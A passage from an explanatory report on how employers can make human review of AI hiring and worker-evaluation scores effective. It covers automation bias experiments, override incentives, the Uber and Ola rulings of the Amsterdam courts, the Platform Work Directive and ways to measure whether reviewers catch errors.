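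Some evidence for the idea comes from other fields. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments on industrial process control in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. The EDPS cites one of these experiments for the same point. An employer could build such a training exercise from 30 applications for a job it has already filled, with misleading scores on six of them.

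Relying less on a tool is an improvement only if the tool is unreliable enough to warrant it. People can overreact to a single bad recommendation, so the trainer should also say how often the tool is right. The two authorities differ on whether the exercise should continue in live work. The EDPS suggests inserting simulated anomalies at unpredictable moments, as in airport X-ray screening. AESIA would confine forced errors to test environments because they could cause real errors in live use.

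### Who may overrule a score or stop the tool

A reviewer has real authority if they can put a low-scoring applicant through to an interview without asking anyone. Many advisers in Poland's job centres lacked this kind of authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm.

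Guidelines matter even where managers are supportive. The Joint Research Centre's professionals asked for clearer ones. An employer can provide these by writing down a few examples, such as a career break that lowered a score or a foreign qualification the tool didn't recognise.

Any reviewer should be able to hold back the rejection emails for the vacancy they are working on. Suspending the tool altogether affects every applicant, so one named person, with a deputy, should make that decision, and it shouldn't be someone whose hiring targets depend on the tool. AESIA adds that the organisation needs a plan for carrying on without the system. Without one, an employer with 1,000 applications waiting will be very reluctant to suspend the tool.

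### What an override costs the reviewer

If reviewers must give a written reason for departing from the score but can approve it with one click, each override takes a minute or two, and a tired reviewer will override only in the clearest cases. If managers also blame a bad hire on whoever departed from the score, deferring to the tool is safer for the reviewer as well as quicker.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what blame does to a decision. Their examples are judges and doctors, but the arithmetic also fits hiring. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting an applicant. Let *a* be the cost to the reviewer of rejecting someone suitable, *b* the cost of forwarding someone unsuitable, and *d* the extra cost of having made that second mistake against the tool's advice. A reviewer who wants to keep their own expected cost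 low forwards the applicant only if the probability that the applicant is suitable is at least

(b + d) / (a + b + d).

| What the reviewer faces | How sure they must be that the applicant is suitable |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost 1, no extra blame | 50% |
| The same, but every override also takes effort worth 0.2 | 60% |
| Both mistakes cost 1, plus blame of 2 for a failed override | 75% |
| The same blame, but missing someone suitable costs only 0.25 | 92% |

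The effort of writing a reason is an addition to their model. It differs slightly from blame because the reviewer has to make the effort even when the override is right. The last row may be the most realistic for screening, since employers rarely find out which of the people they rejected were suitable. A reviewer in that position could be 90% sure the tool was wrong and still find it safer to agree.

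The percentages come from a model, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how recruiters behave. The obvious remedy is to make the two options take equal effort. The software can prompt reviewers to write one sentence about every decision, citing something in the file. At 15 seconds each, that takes about an hour for 250 files. This will fail if reviewers paste the same sentence every time, so someone has to read a few of them.

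McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the tool as well. If reviewers are afraid to overrule a particular recommendation, the tool should make that recommendation less often, and it should make no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. An employer could ask the vendor to remove the rejection flag from applicants near the cut-off.

A target for the number of overrides would encourage reviewers to reject good recommendations. Speed targets can undo all of these measures. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and welfare records, and the agency issued debt notices based on the results. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

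### Who takes the blame when the tool is wrong

Madeleine Elish, whose work the EDPS quotes, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

The argument depends on reviewers having little control over a decision but being visibly responsible for it. In hiring, the vendor chooses what the score measures, a manager sets the cut-off, and someone else decides that one recruiter can handle 300 files in an afternoon. The recruiter controls only whether to accept the recommendation, but their name is on the rejection, and anyone who looks at the file afterwards can see what the recruiter should have noticed. If the rejections are discriminatory, the employer can quickly discipline the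 recruiter without changing the tool, the cut-off or the staffing.

A serious argument for human oversight is that it ensures someone can be held legally responsible, since AI has no legal personality and can't be liable for anything (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025). But holding a reviewer responsible seems fair only if they had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. Corrêa and colleagues also find that the Act gives too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight.

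An employer can therefore write down in advance who is responsible for what. The head of recruitment might be responsible for the cut-off and the reviewing hours, the buyer of the tool for its suitability, and the reviewer for following the procedure. The EDPS recommends that the root-cause analysis after a failure start with the working conditions rather than the individual. The employer should also promise not to punish a reasoned override that turns out badly, and keep that promise the first time it happens, because the other reviewers will notice.

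Reminding reviewers that they are responsible may achieve little. AESIA reads the Act's provision on automation bias as a way to make people aware that they have final responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a message in an experiment where people preselected applicants using a dashboard, and it did not make them check more. Some flight-simulator studies did find less automation bias when people were accountable for their accuracy. The findings may differ because holding people accountable requires someone to look at their results.

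### Judging before seeing the score

If reviewers read the CV before seeing the tool's score, the score can't influence what they look for. They also form their own opinion, which they can compare with the tool's output. The EDPS suggests asking for this prior decision in tasks that aren't urgent, and screening is rarely urgent.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, randomly assigned 122 people in a hiring task to see an automated ranking before reading about the applicants, to see it afterwards, or to work without one. Over five rounds, people who saw it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff. The published summary mentions no gain in accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence that reviewers like seeing the ranking afterwards than that it helps them choose better people.

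Having reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's output doesn't cancel its influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case and then saw an AI's answer. On average they moved about halfway towards it, and time pressure strengthened the effect. In another experiment outside hiring, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale lowered the odds of switching by 42%, whether or not the first answer was right. The experiment had only 27 participants, but it suggests that judging first also makes people less likely to correct mistakes they are confident about.

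Whether reviewers judge a file before or after seeing the AI's score may matter most when they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people without advice declined to judge about 35% of the time, but those with AI advice did so only 1% of the time. A reviewer who records "unsure" before seeing the score has identified a file that needs a second look, but may never feel that doubt if the score comes first.

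This arrangement requires someone to read every file under review properly, which takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save. It fails when a hurried reviewer enters any answer just to unlock the score. It also fails if the files arrive in folders called "shortlist" and "rejected", because the reviewer then knows the recommendation before opening the CV.

Recording the reviewer's decision both before and after they see the tool's answer is useful in any case. If a reviewer agrees with the tool but recorded no decision beforehand, nobody can tell whether the tool changed their mind. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, collected a first choice for this reason.

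### Hiding the rank or withholding advice

An employer can give reviewers the shortlist without the tool's ranking. A ranking draws attention to the top of the list, and even reviewers who mean to use their own judgement may start from the tool's number and adjust up or down. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* describes calculated scores as anchors in this sense.

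There is little direct evidence from hiring. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing reviewers less condensed data, but the difference they found was in how long people looked at the summary page. If the tool is accurate, hiding the rank also removes useful information, and reviewers may spend as long on the weakest candidate as on the strongest. The software must also shuffle the list, or its order will reveal the rank.

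In a more selective version, the tool gives advice designed for the cases that people find hard. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online hiring game with 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

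All the applicants for engineering roles were good, so participants didn't need help with them. The ordinary algorithm still included them in its calculation and recommended hiring everyone of personality type E. The redesigned algorithm left them out and recommended against hiring type E, which was better advice for the sales and communications roles. Participants did better with advice redesigned in this way than with ordinary advice. Participants using the best version also did better than people alone and the best algorithm alone.

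The game was far simpler than real hiring. A chart showed participants how role and personality combined, and they knew exactly what information the algorithm lacked. Still, the result shows a problem with buying software based on its accuracy figure, because the ordinary algorithm was the most accurate one possible on its own but helped its users less.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer compare the tool's reasoning with the CV. Kalff and Simbeck tested this by randomly giving each of their HR managers one of three additions to the dashboard: a list of the features that mattered, a "what if?" statement of what would have changed the result, or the tool's general ranking criteria. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after.

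| Explanation | Low self-rated AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

*Statistically significant change.

All three additions made the managers rate the dashboard more favourably, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Only one group understood it better, and its starting score was unusually low, which may explain part of the improvement. The ranking criteria lowered understanding in every group. Every manager saw the plain dashboard first, and none saw it twice, so tiredness could explain some of the declines. Even so, the explanations raised the managers' ratings much more consistently than they improved understanding.

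The EDPS counts the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption, and describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. But it also recommends that systems explain their decisions, citing research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when tasks were hard. Employers will need some explanation of the score anyway, to answer applicants who ask for one. The safest format for reviewers is probably a short list of the features the tool used, each linked to the place in the CV where the tool found it.

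A confidence level helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing the model's confidence helped people match their trust to it, and another on diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance. Neither experiment involved hiring. A confidence level can also be wrong, and recruiters may hold the tool's uncertainty against the applicant.

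### Criteria written before the applications arrive

Reviewers who rate each applicant on the same few requirements have less room to change their standards to fit the AI's score or to favour someone they like. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* reports laboratory experiments in which people received the same information about applicants but different tools for handling it. Those who had a job analysis and a rating form made somewhat better choices, particularly when the researchers also gave them a reason to make an effort. The experiments did not involve AI, so they support structured criteria in general but do not show that such criteria protect against a bad AI recommendation.

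Writing the criteria takes perhaps an hour per role. Reviewers can get around them by deciding first and then filling in the ratings to match. Criteria copied from the vendor's settings don't help, because the reviewer will then repeat the tool's assessment by hand.

The *Tutorial* goes further and favours adding up the ratings by a fixed rule. It predicts, but does not show, that letting people adjust the total would make the method more popular and less accurate. An employer could mostly follow this advice by allowing adjustments only for facts that the ratings don't cover.

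### A second independent reader

The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle". One person can check another's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. Independent judgement takes more work, but a second reviewer who sees both the tool's recommendation and a colleague's approval of it has two reasons to agree.

The EDPS's evidence for the benefits is weak because it cites only one paper, from 2010. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But those crews decided jointly, so the study provides little evidence about independent readers.

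Overrides could be more accurate if two reviewers had to reach the same conclusion independently. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, and the better tool was right about 85% of the time. Suppose reviewers are as accurate as those recruiters, and their errors are unrelated to each other's and to the tool's. A single reviewer would disagree with the tool and be right in 10.8% of cases (0.72 × 0.15), and disagree and be wrong in 23.8% (0.28 × 0.85), so only 31% of overrides would be correct. If an override required two reviewers to agree independently, those figures would be 7.8% and 6.7%, and 54% of overrides would be correct.

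So with a second reader, overrides would slightly improve this tool's decisions instead of making them worse. The real gain would be smaller, because two people reading the same CV often make the same mistake. Since each file has to be read twice, it makes sense to use a second reader only for disputed files.

### Searching beyond the list

An employer with many applications can imitate the later manual searches in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* by searching the rejected ones for a requirement that the tool may have overlooked, such as a licence or a language. A search takes minutes and finds people a random sample would probably miss.

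Nobody has tested separately how much this adds. It is likely to fail when the recruiter searches for the same job titles and keywords that the tool already rewards. Searching for evidence of a skill works better. A recruiter filling a supervisor's job could search for "rota" or "night shift" as well as "supervisor".

### Warnings and bias training

A warning is the cheapest measure and can have some effect if it is specific. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, participants warned of possible system errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly. Participants who checked more also selected better-suited applicants, but this correlation doesn't prove that the warning improved anyone's choices.

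The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, followed a discriminatory tool as often as a fair one despite an explicit warning. Both results can be true, because one experiment measured checking and the other whom people chose. A reviewer may check a file more carefully and still not know how much to correct for a tool's preference for men.

Evidence from aviation supports teaching reviewers about automation bias. In the flight-simulator study with crews, participants who were taught about the bias and told to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify. General training on prejudice has less support in this setting, since it's unclear whether the small effect of the implicit association test lasts. An hour on this tool's known mistakes is probably more useful than an hour on bias in general. Any warning will become less effective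 as people get used to it, and a very strong one may make them distrust good recommendations too.

### A review procedure for a shortlist

This procedure uses the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, of whom the tool shortlists 150. The times assume three minutes per file. No study has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Write the criteria.** Before the advert goes out, the hiring manager and recruiter agree on four to six requirements and what counts as evidence for each. They mark the ones that no applicant can do without.

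2. **Assign the people and hours.** The employer names a first reader, a second reader and the person who can suspend the tool. It sets aside about 18 hours for reading and keeps them out of any speed target. Both readers practise on old applications with some misleading scores.

3. **Mix the files.** Software combines the 150 shortlisted applications with the 50 just below the cut-off and 50 random rejections. It shuffles them and hides the scores, the ranks and the group each file came from. It also hides names and photos if it can.

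4. **Judge without the score.** The first reader rates each applicant on the criteria, chooses "interview", "reject" or "unsure", and writes one sentence pointing to something in the file. This takes 12.5 hours.

5. **Compare with the tool.** The software records the reader's decision next to the recommendation. AESIA also wants a log of both what the system proposed and what the person decided. A reader who is right nine times out of ten would disagree with this tool on about 80 of the 250 files.

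6. **Get a second judgement.** The second reader receives the disputed and unsure files, mixed with about 20 on which the first reader and the tool agreed. The second reader sees neither answer. For 100 files, this takes another five hours. The 20 agreed files give some idea of how often the first reader and the tool make the same mistake.

7. **Settle the differences.** If both readers reach the same decision, it stands, whatever the tool recommended. If they disagree or remain unsure, the hiring manager looks at the file, both sets of reasons and the score, and decides. An employer that has never tested its tool can be more generous and interview anyone whom either reader would put through.

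8. **Look at the totals before sending rejections.** The separate checker compares selection rates between groups for the tool, the first reader and the final list. Several similar errors, such as three low scores after career breaks, are enough to hold back the emails and call in the person who can suspend the tool. The checker also searches the 750 unopened files for an essential requirement that the tool may have missed. The problem under Article 22 of the GDPR remains for everyone whose file nobody reads.

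9. **Interview without the score.** As in the *Better Together* trials, the interviewers don't see the tool's assessment. They also don't learn whether a reader reinstated the applicant. Afterwards, both readers find out how the people they disagreed about performed.

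## Reviewing AI evaluations of current workers

The AI Act sets the same oversight duties for software that scores workers' performance, ranks them for promotion or flags them for dismissal as for software that ranks CVs. But a manager works with the person being evaluated, can ask what happened, and may gain or lose from the decision, whereas a recruiter knows an applicant mostly from a file.

### How reviewing a score differs from reviewing a CV

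Applicants decide what goes in their CVs, but workers may never see the data behind their performance scores, which come from scanners, phone systems, vehicle trackers and customer ratings. These data usually record what happened but not why. A phone system registers that a call took 14 minutes, but not that the caller had just lost her husband and needed help closing his account. A manager also can't read such data the way a recruiter reads a CV. A warehouse worker who scans 100 items an hour produces about 15,000 records a month, so the manager depends on the software's summary.

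Some low scores are due to chance. If a call centre has 400 agents and its software flags the lowest-scoring 5% each month, it will flag 20 people every time, even when everyone has done well. If half of the variation in monthly scores comes from lasting differences between agents and half from chance, an agent who scores two standard deviations below average this month will, on average, score one below it next month. The manager should therefore look at earlier months before acting on a flag. There is time to do this properly, because spending an hour on each of the 20 flags takes 20 hours a month, compared with 50 hours to read 1,000 CVs for three minutes each.

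A longer record can mislead too, because a score may affect the work that the next score measures. Suppose a delivery company lets its highest-scoring couriers choose their shifts first. Couriers make three deliveries an hour on busy evenings and two on quiet afternoons. One courier's score drops after a week of punctures, and only quiet afternoons are left when she chooses. She then makes two deliveries an hour for nine weeks, which keeps her score low. Her manager sees ten weeks of low scores and concludes that she is slow. To find the mistake, the manager would have to compare her with other couriers on the same shifts.

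Workers also adapt to what the software measures. A call-centre worker whose score depends on short calls may transfer difficult callers to a colleague, which raises the worker's own score and lowers the colleague's. A manager who sits near them may know this, and that kind of knowledge is the main reason to expect a manager to improve on the software's evaluations.

However, the same manager may have an interest in the result. A manager who wants to get rid of a worker for complaining about unpaid overtime can accept that worker's low score and override a friend's. This selective adherence is harder to detect than in hiring, because the manager can always claim to know something that isn't in the data. The manager may also have caused the low score, for example by giving the worker the worst shifts. Someone outside the team should therefore also review the evidence before a dismissal.

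An employer has a better chance of discovering its mistakes when evaluating current workers than when hiring, because an underrated worker is still there and can object, while an applicant below the cut-off leaves the process. Workers whose scores are too high have no reason to complain, so complaints reveal only scores that are too low. Once the employer has dismissed someone, it can't find out how they would have performed.

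### What Uber's software flagged and what its staff did

When an AI system flags a worker for dismissal, the worker can respond only if someone asks them before acting on the flag. This was important in three linked judgments by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023, two concerning Uber and one concerning Ola, another ride-hailing company. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reported that the court found largely in favour of the drivers.

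Four drivers brought the case about closed accounts. Uber had sent each of them a message saying it had deactivated their account because of fraud, and three of the messages gave no details. Uber told all four that the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers argued that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

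Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software, ERAF, first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings to confirm or rule out fraud. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case.

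As written, Uber's review process was better than many employers'. Two people had to look at each case, and the protocols required them to consider more than the flag. The lower court accepted Uber's argument about human involvement, but the appeal court overturned that finding (Turner, 2023).

### Why the court was not convinced

The appeal court found that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. WageIndicator reports that Uber offered no examples or figures. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. It concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that the decisions were therefore solely automated.

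The other driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make human involvement plausible.

Uber lost because it could not show what staff in Kraków had contributed to the decisions by reading the files. The court did not find that the files had gone unread. Uber's protocols described what staff were supposed to do, but the court wanted to know what they had done in these cases. An employer that expects to defend a dismissal should therefore record what the reviewer examined, what the worker said and why the reviewer reached the decision.

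An interview is also imperfect evidence, since a manager can listen to the worker and then follow the software's recommendation regardless. But it can give the reviewer facts missing from the software's data. For example, a driver flagged for suspicious detours might explain that the police had closed a bridge.

### Ola's scores and the right to an explanation

In the Ola case, drivers sought information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's summary. In the second Uber case, drivers asked about their average ratings and the systems that match drivers with passengers and set prices in advance.

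*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists what the court treated as automated decisions in the three cases, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts. A score can therefore count as a decision before anyone loses their job, which is close to the Court of Justice's later reasoning in *SCHUFA*. An employer that carefully reviews dismissals may still have a problem if nobody reviews the ratings that determine who gets the best-paid shifts.

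Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade them. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all information about the automated decisions from the three drivers. Without such information, a driver who denies the fraud can't point out the mistake in the decision.

### What followed the judgments

In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision, which had established the right to an explanation. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

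The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026, following a separate complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found that Uber had blocked accounts without any human involvement. Uber blocked some accounts temporarily after a suspicion of fraud, and others temporarily or permanently after low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, and that Uber has appealed.

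The fine is much larger than the 2023 penalties but is less useful for determining how much review is enough, because the authority found no review at all. Its 2025 draft guidance is more useful on that point. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when a case calls for it.

The law could still become stricter or looser. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also breach Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting that article so that a company would not be barred from leaving a decision to software merely because a person could have made it.

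### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, has stricter rules for digital labour platforms, which are companies like Uber that organise work through an app or website. Its oversight rules cover software that makes decisions or only supports them, whether or not it uses AI. They also protect self-employed people, which matters because platforms often treat drivers and couriers as independent contractors.

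Article 10 requires the platform to evaluate, together with workers' representatives and at least every two years, how individual decisions taken or supported by its systems affect people. The platform must have enough staff to do this and to oversee the systems effectively. These staff need the competence, training and authority to do their job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or a decision that infringed someone's rights, the platform must act to prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

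The protection for reviewers addresses their fear of blame, which can make it seem safer to agree with the software. But it will be difficult to enforce, because a reviewer who loses a bonus after 30 overrides will have trouble proving that the overrides were the reason.

Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent. It also covers temporary blocks, so if a platform's software flags possible fraud overnight, the platform will need a person available to decide whether to block the driver, or will have to let the driver keep working until one is available.

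The paragraph does not specify what this person must do before deciding, so someone who confirms 200 suspensions in ten minutes could still meet the requirement for a human decision. A court could use the reasoning in the Uber case to find that such a person did not really take the decisions, but the directive would be stronger if it made this explicit.

### Reasons and a second look

Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also name a contact person they can discuss the facts with. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

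Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March for late deliveries. The platform must give her written reasons by that day. If she asks for a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to send a sufficiently detailed written reply about her case. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if it can't. However, Article 11(3) requires the correction within two weeks of the platform adopting the decision. Read literally, that is 15 March, nine days before the reply is due. National laws will need to resolve this.

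Article 11, titled "Human review", does not require a different person to do the review, so the platform could give the courier's request to the employee who suspended her. The platform must correct a decision only if it infringed someone's rights. If the courier's score was unfairly low but broke no law, she would get a written reply and perhaps nothing more. Article 11 also excludes some self-employed people whom a 2019 regulation on online platforms treats as business users.

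Article 9 of the directive also makes evaluations easier to contest, because platforms must tell people which main factors their systems use and how much weight each has. A courier who knows that waiting time at restaurants counts against her can keep a record of slow kitchens. Article 7 bans platforms from using these systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, so reviewers should not see such data.

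### How this compares with Article 26 of the AI Act

| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any employer that uses a high-risk AI system | Digital labour platforms |
| What reviewers need | Competence, training, authority and support | Competence, training and authority to override, plus enough staff |
| Protection for reviewers | No specific rule in Article 26 | No dismissal, discipline or other bad treatment for doing the job |
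| Who decides on a dismissal | No specific rule | A human being |
| Regular checks | Monitoring based on the provider's instructions | Monitoring, and an evaluation with workers' representatives at least every two years |
| What the worker can demand | An explanation of certain harmful decisions (Article 86) | An explanation, written reasons for serious decisions, and a review with a reply within two weeks |
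| Start | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2026, once national law contains the rules |

The directive gives individual workers more protection than the AI Act does, but it covers far fewer employers. A warehouse company that employs its own staff is not a digital labour platform, so its workers can't rely on the directive's Articles 10 and 11, even if its software rates them the same way a platform rates couriers. They depend on the GDPR, national employment law and, from December 2027, the AI Act.

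Such a company can adopt the directive's rules voluntarily. Protecting reviewers and giving reasons on the day of the decision cost very little. Reviewing decisions within two weeks costs more, but a company that dismisses few people on the basis of scores will receive few requests. The company should also go further than the directive and assign each request to someone who did not make the first decision.

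### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that only four did, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted all of these except Lithuania in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

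About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already adopted parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus had existing laws that give platform workers employment status. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

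The delay matters to workers because a directive normally can't be enforced against a private company until a country writes it into national law. So a courier in France or Germany whose account is closed by a platform this week must still rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

### How far the hiring evidence carries over

There is little direct evidence on how well managers review algorithmic ratings of their own staff. The OECD's survey of managers and the Joint Research Centre's survey of workers measured how common algorithmic tools are, not how often managers catch wrong ratings. Measuring that would require an experiment in which managers assess people they supervise using ratings, some of which the researchers know to be wrong.

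Until someone runs an experiment on evaluations of current workers, the hiring experiments are the closest substitute. Their results on close choices probably apply to many promotions. Participants in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed the tool when the candidates were equally good. A director who has to promote two of five team leaders and hardly knows any of them is in a similar position. A manager who has worked with all five for a year knows more about them, so the ranking should have less influence.

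It is less clear whether overrides would improve accuracy. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, people hired by managers who overrode recommendations more often tended to leave sooner, but those managers knew the applicants only from recruitment. A line manager has observed the worker for months and sees how earlier judgements turned out.

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that a manager's overrides are more likely to help when the manager is a better judge than the software to begin with. A ward manager is probably better at judging how a nurse deals with frightened patients, so overrides may well help there. But the manager's impression of how many patients each nurse saw last month is probably less accurate than the software's count.

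Reviewers are likely to find unequal treatment of groups even harder to notice in evaluation than in hiring. Most users of the biased tool in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment missed the pattern even after seeing 16 applicants. A manager with a team of eight may have only one part-time worker, whose low score looks like an individual case. An HR department that compares 75 such teams could find that part-time workers score ten points lower in most of them. Detecting such a pattern therefore requires comparing scores across teams, however good the individual managers are.

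Those experiments include nothing quite like the personal relationship between a manager and a worker. A recruiter never has to face most of the people they reject, but a manager who confirms a low score may have to discuss it with the worker the next day. The manager might therefore check the score more carefully, raise every low score to avoid an argument, or blame the software and claim to have had no say in the decision. Hiring results can't show which of these responses is most common.

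### A low score caused by a faulty scanner

Suppose a warehouse expects its workers to pick 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds. One worker's handheld scanner has a damaged lens and fails to read a quarter of the labels. Each failure delays her by 40 seconds, which adds an average of ten seconds per item, so she picks one every 46 seconds, or 78 an hour. She uses this scanner on 18 of her 20 shifts in a month. On the other two, she has a working one and picks 100 an hour. Her average for the month is about 80. The software flags everyone below 85 and recommends a final warning.

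The manager opens a dashboard that shows the worker's average, the target, her rank in the team and four weeks of similar results. The figures are all correct, so checking the calculation would reveal no mistake, and a second manager looking at the same screen would probably agree with the first. To catch the error in the evaluation, the reviewer needs information that separates the worker's performance from the effects of her equipment.

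| What the reviewer checks | If she were simply slow | What her records show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | About 46 seconds for most items | 36 seconds for three-quarters of items, 76 for the rest |
| Her output with different scanners | About the same | 78 an hour with one, 100 with another |
| Colleagues' output with her scanner | About 100 an hour | About 78 an hour |
| Her earlier months | Probably also low | About 100 an hour until she got this scanner |
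| Fault reports and repairs | Nothing relevant | Reports of failed scans |

Some of these checks are weak on their own. Two good shifts could be luck, and a new worker has no earlier months to compare. Colleagues' results with the same scanner are the best evidence because they show whether the problem persists when someone else uses it. The reviewer can see them only if the software records which scanner each person used, so an employer should check this before buying the system.

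If the software doesn't record this, the manager has to ask the worker. She may say immediately that her scanner often needs two or three attempts. She is more likely to mention it if she knows that the score counts the time between scans. She may also have reported the fault weeks ago to a shift leader who did nothing. That shift leader now has a reason to prefer the explanation that she is slow, and so should not review the flag.

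Besides cancelling the warning, the employer has to remove or recalculate the month's score of 80, which would otherwise stay in her record and could count against her in the next promotion round. It should also find out who else used the scanner, because the software may have flagged them too.

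## Testing whether the review works

A manager who traces a low score to a faulty scanner has caught one wrong recommendation, but the employer doesn't know how many other wrong recommendations its managers have confirmed. The employer can most easily measure the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but this provides very little evidence of whether the changes were right.

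### Why the override rate settles so little

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations about whom to interview, and 850 of them are right. Two reviewers each go through all 1,000.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 15 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 60 | 5 |
| Accuracy after review | 83% | 86% |
| Catch rate | 27% | 10% |

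Accuracy after review is the share of final decisions that are right. The tool alone scores 85%. Compared with that baseline, A makes the decisions worse and B makes them slightly better. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. A corrects 40 of 150, and B corrects only 15.

Gaube and colleagues accept more than one standard of effective oversight. One is error detection, which means noticing bad output and deciding whether to override it. A catches more errors than B. A more demanding standard is synergy, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. B meets this standard if B would have been right less than 86% of the time without the tool.

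If both reviewers overrode only rejections, A forwarded 25 more suitable applicants than B, but also 55 more unsuitable ones. The employer should then prefer A only if missing a suitable applicant is more than 2.2 times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one.

The override rate doesn't show any of this. With this tool, a reviewer who overrides 100 recommendations could end up anywhere from 75% accurate, if every override is wrong, to 95% accurate, if every one is right. But the rate does limit how many errors a reviewer can have corrected. B, for example, can't have corrected more than 20 of the 150. If a tool is known to make many mistakes, a very low override rate therefore proves that most of them get through.

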